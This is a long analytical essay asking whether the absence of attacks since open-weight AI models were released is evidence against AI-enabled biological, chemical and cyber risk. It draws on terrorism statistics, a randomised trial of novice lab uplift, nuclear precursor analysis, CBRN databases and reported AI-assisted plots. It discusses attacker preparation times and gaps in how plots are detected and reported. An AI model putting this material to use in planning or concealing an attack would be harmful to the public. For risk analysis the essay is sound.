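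The estimated probability of an attack on this scale over four decades was 11 percent with a log-normal curve, 19 percent with a stretched exponential, and 30 and 35 percent with two versions of a power law. All four curves fit the recorded attacks acceptably, so we can't tell from the data which is right. Such an attack was therefore unlikely in any given year, but one in four decades was not a statistical anomaly.

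Nobody had carried out a terrorist attack as deadly as September 11 in the nearly 34 years before it. If attacks had come at a steady pace, Clauset and Woodard's estimates imply a 70 to 91 percent chance of a gap that long. Three decades without such an attack were therefore not proof of safety in August 2001, because such a gap was likely even with the danger present. Clauset and Woodard also got similar results from data that stopped in 1998, so someone could have estimated the danger beforehand, though probably nobody would have thought to choose that death toll as the threshold.

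They estimated the chance of a chemical or biological attack on that scale separately, at 2.3 percent over the 40 years, with a 90 percent interval from 0 to 8.5 percent. That is about one attack every 1,700 years. If AI made such attacks ten times as frequent, the chance of seeing none in two years would still be about 99 percent.

These estimates assume that terrorism works roughly the same way from decade to decade. Clauset and Woodard say this is unlikely to hold in the long term. Paddock (2013) reports in *Editorial* that other statisticians questioned both how the two modelled extreme attacks and whether terrorist attacks are independent of one another. The assumption is a particular problem for open models, since the dispute is about whether a new technology has changed the rate of attacks. The estimates are still useful for showing how long a real danger can go unnoticed in the record.

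The decades after the Second World War are an even longer quiet period, which historians call the "long peace" because the great powers stopped fighting one another directly. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) tested whether the rate of large wars had really changed. He examined 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and defined a large war as one in the deadliest quarter, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. There were 19 large wars up to 1939, an average of one every 6.2 years, and five from 1940 to 2003, an average of one every 12.8 years.

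For 64 years, large wars had apparently occurred at half their earlier rate. But when Clauset simulated histories in which the underlying risk never changed, 62 percent of them contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful. He calculated that the pattern would have to last about another 100 years to become statistically significant. Having no large wars after 2003 would have shortened that time by only a few decades.

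Part of the reason is that people noticed the long peace after it had begun. If someone had picked those 64 years in advance, the chance of five or fewer large wars would have been 15 percent, based on a simple Poisson calculation at the average rate. The 62 percent is higher because a peaceful stretch anywhere in the 181 years would have attracted attention. People judging the quiet after open-weight releases have a similar choice of starting points, from R1 in January 2025 to the much stronger models of mid-2026, and should choose one before they count.

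The apparent fall in the rate of large wars was about 0.08 wars a year. The rise in Righetti's scenario is about a tenth of that, so detecting it by waiting would take far longer than detecting the fall in wars. Clauset writes that the data rule out a dramatic shift after 1945 but can't show whether efforts to prevent war are working.

*Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion for the worst wars. Conflicts with at least 10 million casualties have come about 136 years apart on average, so there is a 60 percent chance of 70 years without one even if the underlying risk has not changed. If casualties are scaled to today's population, the average gap falls to 52 years and the chance of 70 quiet years falls to 26 percent. How strongly the long peace suggests a lower risk of such wars therefore depends partly on whether casualties are scaled to population.

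### Is absence of evidence still evidence?

If an attack would make someone more confident that open models are dangerous, then the lack of one has to make that person less confident. Econlib quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that "absence of evidence is always evidence of absence". *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, goes too far when it says that a few decades of relative peace mean "nothing statistically". Some people would make the same complaint about any attempt to play down the quiet after open-weight releases.

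This is correct and follows from the formula, since the factor for a quiet period is always below one when the raised rate is higher. But Yudkowsky adds that the evidence can be very strong or very weak, depending on how likely the supposed cause was to produce a visible effect. His example is gaps in the fossil record. Fossils form so rarely that a missing one is only weak evidence that the animal didn't exist.

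Suppose we start with a 50 percent probability that the higher of Righetti's rates is correct. At least one epidemic in two years would raise that probability to 87 percent, and no epidemic would lower it to 49.6 percent. The average of these two results, weighted by how likely each is, is exactly 50 percent. Because two years without an epidemic are about 99 percent likely, a tiny fall in that case is enough to balance the large rise that an epidemic would cause.

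The philosopher Elliott Sober argues similarly that finding a fossil that links two species supports common ancestry much more strongly than a continuing gap counts against it. This summary comes from a critic, Nunley, in *Fossils, Fishnets, Fine-tuning…and Flaws in Elliott Sober's Defense of Common Ancestry*. Nunley objects that the argument doesn't answer the most serious problem that the fossil record poses for gradual evolution. The same imbalance doesn't hold for every claim about attacks. If the choice is between 0.1 and one attack a year, two quiet years favour the lower rate by a factor of six, while at least one attack in that time would favour the higher rate by a factor of less than five.

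### Can any quiet period count against a modest claim?

If two quiet years barely change an estimate of 1 percent a year, a sceptic may suspect that no number of quiet years would change it much. The warning would then seem unfalsifiable, meaning that no possible observation could show it to be wrong.

Evidence about probabilities rarely refutes a claim outright. Sober, in *Intelligent Design and Probability Reasoning*, argues that an observation can be very improbable under a hypothesis without making the hypothesis improbable. It counts against the hypothesis only in comparison with a rival that made the observation more probable. A predicted rate of one attack a year gave two quiet years a probability of only 14 percent. That doesn't refute the prediction by itself, but a rate of one attack every ten years gave the same two years a probability of 82 percent, so the quiet years favor the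 lower rate.

An estimate of 1 percent a year can be tested the same way, but only very slowly. The number of quiet years needed for 10-to-1 evidence is 2.3 divided by the difference between the two annual rates, so anyone who states both rates has also said how long a quiet period would change their mind. If that period is 270 years, the claim is falsifiable in principle, but waiting is not a useful way to test it.

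The sceptic is right to complain about warnings that give no rate. Anthropic's 2023 warning about biological risks, for example, didn't say how many attacks to expect, so nobody can put it into the formula. The sceptic is also right to object when someone predicts an attack within a year, sees none, and then claims to have meant a small yearly risk. That person should lower their estimate and admit that their earlier prediction did badly.

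Researchers can also test modest claims without waiting for an attack. For instance, they can check some of Righetti's six numbers by measuring how many science graduates complete laboratory work with a model's help. The trial of novices with mid-2025 models lowered forecasters' median estimate of the chance of an epidemic by a third, a much larger change than two quiet years would justify for a risk that small.

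A quiet period doesn't make a high estimate more believable. It is evidence against a 1 percent risk, though only slight evidence. Someone who gave Righetti's raised rate a 5 percent chance two years ago should now give it 4.9 percent, and someone who gave it 90 percent should now give it 89.8 percent. They still disagree almost as much as before, and both estimates have to rest mainly on other evidence.

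## Does the clock start when a model is released?

The calculations so far count every month after a release. But a model can't lead to an attack until it is good enough to help, and attackers then need time to find it, learn to use it and prepare. Effective exposure is the part of the observation window in which a capable model could have led to a completed attack. For biological attacks by novices, it may still be close to zero, even though nearly two years have passed since DeepSeek released R1.

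### Could the models help enough?

The best evidence comes from a randomised laboratory trial. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on tasks that stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use AI chatbots. Everyone got four hours of training in using chatbots beforehand, but no biology training beyond safety.

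The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that doesn't cause disease. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A rough 95 percent range from the counts runs from 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better. That falls short of the 10-point gain in Righetti's main AI scenario, though he had in mind graduates making influenza over three months. (Righetti is also one of the trial's two senior authors.)

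Hong and colleagues later pooled the results of all five tasks in the trial and estimated that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have had no effect or even made success less likely. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than the main result. Still, the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. AI seems to have helped people more with getting started than with finishing.

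The participants' records suggest some reasons. The chatbots often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work for the chatbot to assess. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells than people who used it less, and both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

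For the whole core sequence, the pooled estimate is 1.3 times, and its interval again includes the possibility of no effect. Righetti's model implies about a 1 percent chance each year that a lone actor releases a virus without AI help. If the pooled estimate is right and carries over to real attacks, the chance with AI help would be 1.3 percent. The probability of no release in two years would then be 98.0 percent without AI help and 97.4 percent with it. Two years without a release would be likely either way, so they can't show whether the uplift is real.

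The trial can't settle the question for people who already have training. A biologist can spot a chatbot's mistakes and ask it better questions, and in Righetti's model people with biology PhDs account for most of the risk that exists without AI. The trial also gave participants a laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

### How do the open models of 2026 compare?

The participants used closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They began with Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5, o3 and others of that generation, and had GPT-5 for the last two weeks. The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate filters that developers use to block dangerous answers. People can also run open-weight models without these filters.

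The best open models of that summer scored close behind the closed ones on written tests. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* describes tests that OpenAI ran before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. On questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model, and DeepSeek's R1 (May version) and Moonshot's Kimi K2 did about as well. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that o3 still led on a set of virology questions, but that every model tested beat the average human score of 40 percent. If written tests predict practical help, the open models of mid-2025 would have helped the novices in the trial about as little as the closed ones did.

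The open models of late 2026 do well on tests of this kind. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which accompanied the company's own open-weight model, gives virology scores of 56.4 percent for GLM-5.2, 52 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 50.5 percent for Kimi K3, compared with 21.1 percent for human experts. OpenAI reported such a different human score that the two sets of results can't be compared, so they don't show how far open models have improved since 2025. Epoch AI's general index is a better guide to the timing. Kimi K2.6 roughly matched GPT-5 on it in April 2026, so open models probably didn't become clearly better than the models in the trial until about then.

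It is unknown whether the newer models would help a novice in a laboratory. The trial's models had also outscored human experts on written tests, but the people who used them did no better on the main measure than those who didn't. No published laboratory trial seems to have tested 2026 models. The evidence therefore counts against the claim that R1 gave novices substantial help, but not against the same claim about GLM-5.2.

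### How long does an attacker take?

Righetti estimates that about 32 percent of people who put at least one month of effort into a biological weapon would put in three months. That share would roughly halve with each further doubling of the time, to 16 percent at six months, 8 percent at a year and 4 percent at two years.

These figures rest partly on old cases. Of 13 CBRN plots since the Second World War, at least 46 percent lasted three months and at least 23 percent a year. Of 14 lone-actor plots after September 2001, mostly with explosives, at least 67 percent lasted three months but only 7 percent a year. The police cut many of these plots short, so the plotters might have gone on longer, but people who give up after a few weeks rarely get into a database. As a rough check, Righetti also looked at New Year's resolutions, which at most 48 percent of people still keep after a year.

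The few people who persist are the most likely to succeed. In the survey Righetti used, the median forecaster gave a science graduate a 0.8 percent chance of making a virus after three months of effort, 3.5 percent after six months and 7 percent after a year. Combining these forecasts with the estimates of how long people persist, he finds that 63 percent of successes would come from people who put in at least a year. On those numbers, if the release of a model in June 2026 led a group of novices to start at once, most of those who eventually succeeded would still be working in the spring of 2027.

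AI might shorten preparation. In an invented example from Righetti, ten people work on a weapon, eight for one month and two for three. One month of work gives a 10 percent chance of success and three months give 50 percent, so on average 1.8 of the ten succeed. If AI lets everyone do three months' work in one, an average of five succeed, and they succeed sooner. Anyone who expects AI to speed up novices that much should expect attacks earlier, and can't also explain the absence of attacks by saying that preparation takes years.

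One statistic seems to contradict the idea that most plotters give up within months. *Patterns of Lone Actor Terrorism in the United States* (Smith, Roberts and colleagues, 2014) covers 264 completed or prevented attacks since 1980 that led to federal charges. Lone actors were arrested an average of more than 1,900 days (over five years) after their first preparatory act, compared with 370 days for members of groups.

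Both findings can be true, because Righetti's estimate includes people who gave up and the 1,900-day figure doesn't. Smith and colleagues could count only people whom prosecutors had charged. The 1,900 days can also cover several attacks. Lone actors made up 6 percent of the terrorists but were responsible for 65 of the incidents. If the 6 percent refers to the 314 people charged in the study, about 19 people were responsible for those 65 incidents, or more than three each on average. Smith and colleagues found no difference between lone actors and groups in how long they took to plan. Someone can also spread three months of work over several years, so the time between two dates doesn't measure effort.

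The time spent planning a single attack is a better guide to the delay after a release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* covers 272 American terrorism cases between 1980 and 2016. A quarter of the plotters took 20 days or less, half took 95 days or less, and three quarters took 285 days or less. Nearly all finished within three years. Timing also varies by type of group. The University of Arkansas's *Research Reveals Patterns of Terrorist Preparation* describes an environmental group that did 85 percent of its preparation within six days of an attack, whereas international terrorists tended to take more than six months. These cases cover terrorism in general, and making a pathogen should take longer than most of them did.

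Cyber attackers can move much faster. The same taxonomy cites the security company Mandiant, which found that in 2025 intruders spent a median of 14 days inside a network before anyone detected them. Only about 6 percent went undetected for more than a year. These figures leave out the work done before the break-in, but people can start using new models quickly at that stage too. University researchers, for example, built their ransomware prototype around gpt-oss-20b within weeks of the model's release.

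For cyberattacks, then, the main uncertainty is when open models became capable enough. The first open model able to complete UK AISI's simulated network attack probably appeared no earlier than August 2026. If so, attackers have had at most about four months to use open models of that strength, and less if they needed time to prepare.

### Motives come in waves

The Poisson model assumes a constant rate of attacks, but the number of people who want to carry one out changes with political movements, wars and propaganda. In 1992, according to Smith and colleagues, the American extreme right began to promote "leaderless resistance", meaning violence by individuals without central direction. The internet later spread propaganda for environmental extremists and for movements inspired by al-Qaeda. The Islamic State's wave of chemical attacks ended as the group lost its territory.

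Motive may now be growing in some places. CNA's *Affiliation Instead of Loneness* (2025) reports that the number of young people radicalised without formal ties to an extremist organisation rose by more than 300 percent between 2013 and 2023. CBRN events in the Maryland database became rarer over the later part of that period, so having more radicalised people did not by itself lead to more plots with these weapons.

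Waves make a short quiet period weaker evidence. Take the earlier illustration in which open models tripled the rate of mass-casualty chemical attacks from 0.1 to 0.3 a year. At constant rates, two quiet years lower a 50 percent estimate to 40 percent. Now suppose that attacks happen only during waves, which cover a quarter of all years. To keep the same averages, the rate during a wave must be 0.4 a year without open models and 1.2 with them. If a two-year window falls entirely inside or outside a wave and nobody can tell which, the chance of quiet is

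without open models: 0.75 + 0.25 × exp(−0.8) = 0.86

with open models: 0.75 + 0.25 × exp(−2.4) = 0.77

Dividing the second by the first gives 0.90, which lowers a probability of 50 percent only to 47 percent. The two years would usually be quiet because hardly anyone was attempting an attack. Such a lull is weak evidence about what would happen if capable open models were available during the next wave.

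### Six months out of twenty-four

By January 2027, 24 months will have passed since R1's release in January 2025. Suppose the first open model that could really help attackers came out nine months after R1, and that attackers then needed another nine months to prepare, about as long as in the slower cases in the American data. Those 18 months of delay would leave six months of effective exposure.

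The odds formula from the previous section still works, but *T* is now half a year instead of two years, because open models could have added attacks only during that half-year. The table shows three of the earlier comparisons recalculated with the shorter *T*.

| Rates compared, per year | 50% becomes, with 24 months of exposure | 50% becomes, with 6 months of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 and 0.05 (any release of a virus by a lone actor in Righetti's model) | 48.0% | 49.5% |
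| 0.1 and 0.3 (illustration) | 40.1% | 47.5% |
| 0.1 and 1 (illustration) | 14.2% | 38.9% |

The delay matters most for the boldest claim. Six quiet months leave a rise to one attack a year quite plausible.

Assuming the same delay for every attacker is a simplification. A more realistic estimate averages the exposure across groups of attackers, counting it as zero for those who need longer than the whole window. In a 24-month window, if half of them have a delay of 12 months and half 24, the average exposure is 6 months, the same as if they all had a delay of 18. If half have a delay of 6 months and half 30, the average delay is still 18 months, but the average exposure is 9. The fastest attackers therefore matter more than the average one, and people who were already plotting when a useful model came out may be among the fastest.

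Exposure also becomes a larger fraction of the window over time. By January 2028, the window in the example will have grown from 24 months to 36, and the exposure from 6 months to 18. Another year without an attack would lower the estimate for the boldest claim from 39 to 21 percent.

### Can this excuse be used for ever?

A sceptic can fairly object that this reasoning is never tested. Whenever the expected period passes without an attack, someone can say that the model wasn't good enough, that the plotters needed longer or that motivation was low at the time. By then a stronger model will have come out, and the clock can start again. Each excuse is plausible on its own, but together they could be used to defend the warning however long the world goes without an attack.

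The objection works against anyone who chooses the delay after seeing the result, but not against someone who commits in advance to a starting date, a preparation time and a rate of attacks. A stronger model starts a new period in which attacks might follow, but predictions about earlier models still count. If someone predicted attacks with R1 and none came, that prediction did badly whatever happens with GLM-5.2. People who find the absence of attacks reassuring also need to explain why attacks should have followed by now.

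Someone could meet the objection by predicting that mass-casualty chemical and biological attacks will happen about once a year from June 2027, instead of once every ten years. This assumes that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, can give novices substantial help and that they need a year to prepare. If there are no such attacks by June 2030, someone who was 50 percent confident in the prediction should lower their confidence to about 6 percent. The prediction covers all such attacks, so testing it doesn't require finding out which model an attacker used.

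With the same starting date and preparation time, there would have to be no attacks until about the end of 2038 for the evidence to reach 10 to 1 against a rise from 0.1 to 0.3 attacks a year. People who claim so small a rise can instead predict when the ability that is supposed to cause it will appear. For example, they might predict that by the end of 2027, in a randomised trial, the share of novices who complete the laboratory work will be at least 10 percentage points higher with an open-weight model than with the internet alone. Righetti's thresholds take this form, and the laboratory work in Hong and colleagues' trial took only eight weeks.

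If the trial clearly failed to find that gain, the result would count against the claim. If it did find the gain, the clock would start on the day the developer released that model, and nobody could move the date later.

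## Should attempts and purchases rise before a mass-casualty attack?

Attempts and purchases should probably rise first if open models mostly help people who couldn't manage an attack on their own. Far more people try to get these weapons than succeed, so a tool that made attacks easier ought to produce more inquiries, purchases and failed attempts before it produced many deaths. Two years without such a rise would be much better evidence than two years without an attack, but only if someone could have detected a rise. If some experts are right about the poison ricin, only about 3 percent of American cases become public. At that rate, two years of public cases would look much the same even if the true number had doubled.

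### Why earlier stages are worth counting

An attack is the last stage of a sequence in which someone gets interested, asks questions, buys materials, tries to make the weapon and uses it. Some people give up or get caught at each stage, so each is more common than the next.

Counting attempts could be much more informative than counting attacks. If we remove the share of people who would succeed from Righetti's model, it gives about 2.6 attempts a year worldwide without AI help and 5.2 with it, assuming that people who would fail try as often as people who would succeed. If someone could see every attempt and counted five in two years, that would favour the lower rate by about 6 to 1 and cut a 50 percent belief in the higher rate to 14 percent. Two years without a release of a virus would cut that belief only to 48 percent.

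Attempts and purchases also come earlier than completed attacks, so a fixed period leaves more time for them to occur. In the previous section's example, only six months of a two-year window were left for completed attacks, but 15 months are left for people to start trying.

Attempts would also plausibly rise if a model made a weapon faster to build and more likely to succeed, and people noticed. Righetti suggests that someone who expects a weapon to take a year, with a 1 percent chance of success, is less likely to try than someone who expects it to take three months, with a 20 percent chance.

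### How nuclear regulators learn from accidents that didn't happen

Nuclear engineers face a similar problem because reactor cores are very rarely damaged, so the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) studies near misses. A review committee recommended this in 1978, and the NRC set up a programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island (Sattison, 2004, *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*).

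The analysts start with reports of things that went wrong at power plants and discard the minor ones. For the rest, they use an event tree, a diagram that begins with a fault, such as losing the water supply that cools the reactor, and splits wherever a safety system could work or fail. In the early studies, analysts estimated each system's chance of failure by comparing how often it had failed with how often plants had needed or tested it. Multiplying the chances along a branch gives the probability of that sequence of failures. Adding the probabilities of the branches that end in a damaged core gives the "conditional core damage probability", the chance that the event would have damaged the core, given what had already gone wrong.

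Suppose a plant loses its main water supply. In this invented example, the backup pumps fail once in 1,000 times and the last-resort cooling fails once in ten, so the chance of core damage is one in 10,000. If the backup pumps were already broken that day, the chance would be one in ten. One loss of water with the pumps broken would therefore add as much to the estimated risk as 1,000 losses with the pumps in working order.

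According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), an event generally counts as a precursor if the probability is at least one in a million, and as a "significant" precursor if it is at least one in 1,000. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* gives a tally for 1969 to 2005. Of 63,005 events and conditions, 262 exceeded one in a million, 26 exceeded one in 1,000 and three exceeded one in ten. (Sattison's yearly counts add up to more than 262, so the tally seems to be incomplete.)

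The first analysts picked out 169 precursors from about 19,400 reports covering 1969 to 1979. They estimated that severe core damage would happen about once every 430 reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year. For 1980 and 1981 they found 58 precursors, so the number per year had not fallen. But the estimated rate of core damage was about one-fourteenth of the earlier estimate, because the events were less dangerous.

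Counting events without weighting them by risk can mislead. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 74 precursors over ten years, two of which account for about 65 percent of the total risk. A count that included the other 72 but missed those two would leave out most of the risk.

Terrorism analysts can weigh near misses too, but they lack most of the conditions that make the method work for nuclear plants. American law requires plants to report these events, and NRC inspectors work permanently at every site, so Sattison calls compliance "virtually absolute". Engineers also know how a plant is built and can work out what else would have had to fail. Attackers, unlike plant equipment, can hide their activity and change their plans when they are watched. The NRC leaves security-related reports out of the programme.

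Even with these advantages, the trend is hard to interpret. Sattison warns against inferring trends in overall risk from the programme's reports, because the rules for selecting events and the models for analysing them changed so much over the years.

### How many attempts produce a weapon?

For CBRN weapons, the nearest equivalent to the NRC's files is the University of Maryland's database. According to War on the Rocks, an online security magazine, the database sorts events by how far they got. "Plot/pursuit" covers everything from a group discussing a weapon to a failed attempt to get one. "Possession" means somebody got a weapon but didn't use it, and the remaining events are attacks.

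Righetti uses these data to estimate how often people who want a CBRN weapon manage to get one:

| Who was trying, and for what | Recorded attempts | Obtained a weapon | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, any CBRN weapon | 581 | 263 | 45% |
| Anyone, a biological weapon | 130 | 26 | 20% |
| Individuals, any CBRN weapon | 82 | 21 | 26% |
| Individuals, a biological weapon | 48 | 10 | 21% |

There are five recorded attempts for every biological weapon obtained. The true ratio is probably higher because, as Righetti notes, successes are easier to observe than failures. The events he counts as successes may also be closer to attacks than to acquisitions, since attacks and attempted attacks make up nearly the same shares of Binder's events, at 48 percent overall and 21 percent for biological weapons. Righetti also cites an older count by Carus, who found 14 cases in the twentieth century of terrorists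 interested in a biological weapon. In eight of those cases, or 57 percent, they got one. The ratio depends a lot on who is counting and what they count as an attempt.

Even a ratio of five to one would be useful. The 130 biological attempts average about 3.8 a year, so two years would produce seven or eight at that rate and 15 at double the rate. A count of seven or eight would be roughly 10 times as likely if the rate had not changed as if it had doubled.

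However, CBRN events have become rarer, so 3.8 is too high a starting point for 2025. If the current rate is one recorded biological attempt a year, a count of two in two years would be less than twice as likely if the rate stayed the same as if it doubled.

The public version of the database can't yet show whether recorded attempts have risen since R1's release, either. START, the Maryland consortium that maintains it, last updated it the month before the release, according to its *Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Event Database Search* page.

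Binder thinks that researchers may learn more about what terrorists can do from abandoned and failed plots than from successful attacks, and 309 of the 593 events ended before an attack. These plots can show what the plotters intended, whom they meant to harm and how capable they were. For open models, the most useful detail would be where a plot broke down. If novices began getting stuck at a later step than before, that would be a change that the number of plots might not show.

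### Eight ricin cases or hundreds?

How strongly the absence of a rise counts as evidence depends on the detection probability, which is the share of real precursors that the person making the estimate learns about. Ricin is a rare case where someone has given numbers for both known and total cases. Righetti found about eight public incidents in the United States this century, or 0.3 a year. Some experts he spoke to felt strongly that more than ten people a year there intend to use ricin, over 30 times as many. If the true number is ten, the public learns of about 3 percent.

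Suppose open models doubled the number of cases from ten to 20 a year. Over two years there would be 40 cases instead of 20, and if 3 percent became public, the expected number of public cases would be 1.2 instead of 0.6. The chance of seeing no public cases would be 30 percent with the doubling and 55 percent without it. Someone who thought a doubling was 50 percent likely and then saw no public cases should lower that to 35 percent. A single public case would put it back at about 52 percent, so two years of public cases can't really distinguish the two rates.

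If every case became public, a count of 20 over the same two years would nearly settle the question. The formula from the section on updating gives a likelihood ratio of exp(40 − 20) ÷ 2^20, or about 460 to 1, in favour of "no change" (20 expected cases) over an increase to 40.

| Share of cases that become public | Expected public cases in two years, no change | Expected public cases in two years, doubled | Evidence for "no change" if that is what happened |
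|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 to 1 with no cases, 0.9 to 1 with one |
| 10% | 2 | 4 | 1.8 to 1 |
| 25% | 5 | 10 | about 5 to 1 |
| 50% | 10 | 20 | about 21 to 1 |
| 100% | 20 | 40 | about 460 to 1 |

At 3 percent, it would take about 25 years on average to collect 10-to-1 evidence that the number had not doubled.

Both numbers behind the 3 percent are uncertain. Righetti doesn't name the experts or say how they arrived at ten a year, and someone who intends to use ricin may never try to make it. The count of eight public cases also looks too low. Binder's percentages imply that about 20 of the 71 events in his separate database of criminal cases involved ricin. If 62 percent of those were American, as in the database as a whole, that is about 12 cases in roughly ten years. The public would then learn of 12 percent of the cases, and collecting 10-to-1 evidence would take about six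 years instead of 25, so two years still wouldn't be enough.

Many cases probably stay hidden. American police forces have no general duty to report an ideologically motivated plot that they stop locally, and they may choose not to publicise it. Officials didn't know about an illegal biology laboratory in Reedley, California, until a breach of building regulations led them to it.

The detection probability also varies by observer. An intelligence analyst who sees most of the ricin cases in a country could reasonably find a flat count reassuring, but someone who sees only the cases reported in its newspapers would have to rely on the analyst's assessment.

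Detection can also change over time. If the police looked harder for AI-assisted plots and the share that became public rose from 3 to 6 percent, public cases would double even if the number of plots stayed the same. The public count would also miss a real doubling in plots if plotters became more careful and that share halved.

### When a missing rise counts as evidence

The reply works only if precursors stay in a fairly stable ratio to attacks, somebody knows roughly what share of precursors gets detected, and whatever makes attacks more likely also makes precursors more common. The ricin example shows how badly the reply can fail when most cases stay hidden, and the other two requirements have problems too.

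The ratio varies widely between movements in the Maryland data. All 22 recorded events involving anti-abortion extremists were attacks or attempted attacks, compared with 70 of 199 involving Islamists and two of 22 involving the extreme right. The movements may differ that much in how often they follow through, or the police may watch some of them more closely and stop more of their plots. Either way, the ratio would change if a different movement became the most active, even without any new technology.

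Failed plots don't reliably precede attacks, either. Binder finds that the yearly number of attacks doesn't closely track the number of plots that stopped short of one. The Islamic State's chemical attacks surged from 2014 to 2017, while failed and abandoned plots rose between 2015 and 2020, with 36 known cases. These plots rose and fell one to two years after the attacks did. The plots could lag because a plot that police break up in Sydney is not an early stage of an attack in Iraq. Binder also thinks that failed plots rose and fell with enforcement, so the count partly measures police effort.

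The number of attempts can also rise or fall for reasons unrelated to AI. Righetti notes that jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s. If a wave like that began now, some of the plotters would probably use open models, and people could easily blame the models for the whole increase. Media hype could also increase attempts by persuading people to try something they still can't do.

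On the other hand, people don't always respond when a weapon becomes more prominent. COVID-19 showed the world how much harm a virus can do, yet it apparently didn't make the Islamic State or al-Qaeda more interested in biological weapons.

Some attackers, such as skilled insiders, would leave few warning signs under any circumstances. The researcher whom the Justice Department blamed for the anthrax letters already worked with anthrax, so he had little need to ask strangers for help or order anything unusual. Binder describes a criminal group in Hawaii that released an irritant chemical in nightclubs five times between 2015 and 2017. The group had diverted the chemical from legitimate use, and its business included a fumigation company, so an order for such a chemical might not have looked odd.

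In Righetti's model, AI help increases the number of biology PhDs who are able to make a virus but not how often they try. As a group, they make an average of one attempt every 22 years, so even an observer who could see every attempt would expect to see none in two years, with or without AI.

This objection to the reply is weaker than it first appears, because a skilled insider needs a model least. The warnings about open weights are mainly about novices, who have to learn, buy and practise, and who often tell others about their plans. Righetti cites two studies in which 21 and 26 percent of lone attackers revealed specific plans, and a third in which 76 percent revealed at least something. But a remark to a friend becomes evidence only if the friend reports it and the police publish it.

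A model could also help people succeed without persuading any more of them to try. Righetti's main scenario comes close to this. An observer who counted attempts by science graduates would see them double. Each attempt would also be 11 times as likely to succeed, so the number that produced a virus in the laboratory would rise 22-fold. If nobody realised how much the model helped, attempts might not rise at all, but the number that produced a virus would still be 11 times as high.

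The number of visible attempts and purchases could even fall. A novice who asks a model on their own computer, instead of a chemist or an online forum, leaves one fewer trace. Righetti's scenario also includes help with planning, and a better-planned attempt has fewer mistakes for the police to notice.

In such cases, how far attempts get is a better measure than how many there are, much as the NRC weighs each event by how close it came to disaster. Historically, 20 percent of people who sought a biological weapon got one, and if models were helping, that share should now be higher. But an increase would also take time to detect. Even if the share had stayed at 20 percent, it would take about 25 recorded attempts to produce 10-to-1 evidence that it had not risen to 40 percent. That would take six or seven years at the long-run rate of 3.8 recorded attempts a year, and longer at the lower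 recent rate. One failed plot could be more informative than several years of counting if investigators recovered the plotter's exchanges with a model and published what the model had helped with.

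## Which AI-assisted plots have come to light?

Researchers have counted at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. In Nigeria, former members of the jihadist group Boko Haram say the group has used chatbots to prepare attacks since 2023. Violent people are clearly using AI for more than propaganda.

There is no comparable evidence that open-weight models have led to more attempts at mass-casualty attacks. Officials most often name ChatGPT, which is closed, and the weapons are mostly guns and bombs. Even in the best-known cases, nobody has shown that the attacker would have failed without AI.

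### Eleven plots in 22 months

The count of eleven comes from *“Tell me how to make a bomb”*, published on 28 October 2026 by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague. The report analyses twelve plots in all, so one presumably dates from before 2025 or took place somewhere else. ICCT looked for cases in which a chatbot helped someone prepare violence, and left out the many extremists who use AI only to make or spread propaganda.

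A plot can get into such a dataset only if the authorities discovered it, found out that the plotter had used AI, and told the public. Even then, they may give few details. In late August, police in Montreal arrested a teenager on suspicion of planning a school attack and alleged that the teenager had used AI "in the potential planning". They have kept the details secret, including which AI was allegedly used.

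Eleven plots in 22 months is one every two months, but that rate alone can't show that AI has caused more plots. The number of AI-assisted plots was bound to rise from zero as people started using chatbots. If the police uncovered 100 plots every year and the share of plotters using a chatbot rose from 5 to 50 percent, AI-assisted plots would increase tenfold even though the total stayed the same. To find out whether AI has led to more violence, researchers would need to know how the total number of plots has changed, or how many now result in an attack.

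### What police and prosecutors have said about single attacks

The table lists the Montreal arrest and four attacks with an alleged or reported link to a chatbot. Not all of them were terrorism. Details of the two bombings come from NBC Los Angeles' *FBI says Palm Springs bombing suspects used AI chat program* (2025), those of the Florida shooting from Broadband Breakfast's *ChatGPT Allegedly Advised Florida Gunman Where and When to Shoot Last Year* (2026), and those of the Canadian shooting from Malay Mail's *‘Happy shooting!’* (2026).

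| Date | What happened | AI tool named | Who made the connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | A soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas | ChatGPT | Police |
| April 2025 | A gunman killed two people at Florida State University | ChatGPT | Florida's attorney general |
| May 2025 | A man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others | none | FBI |
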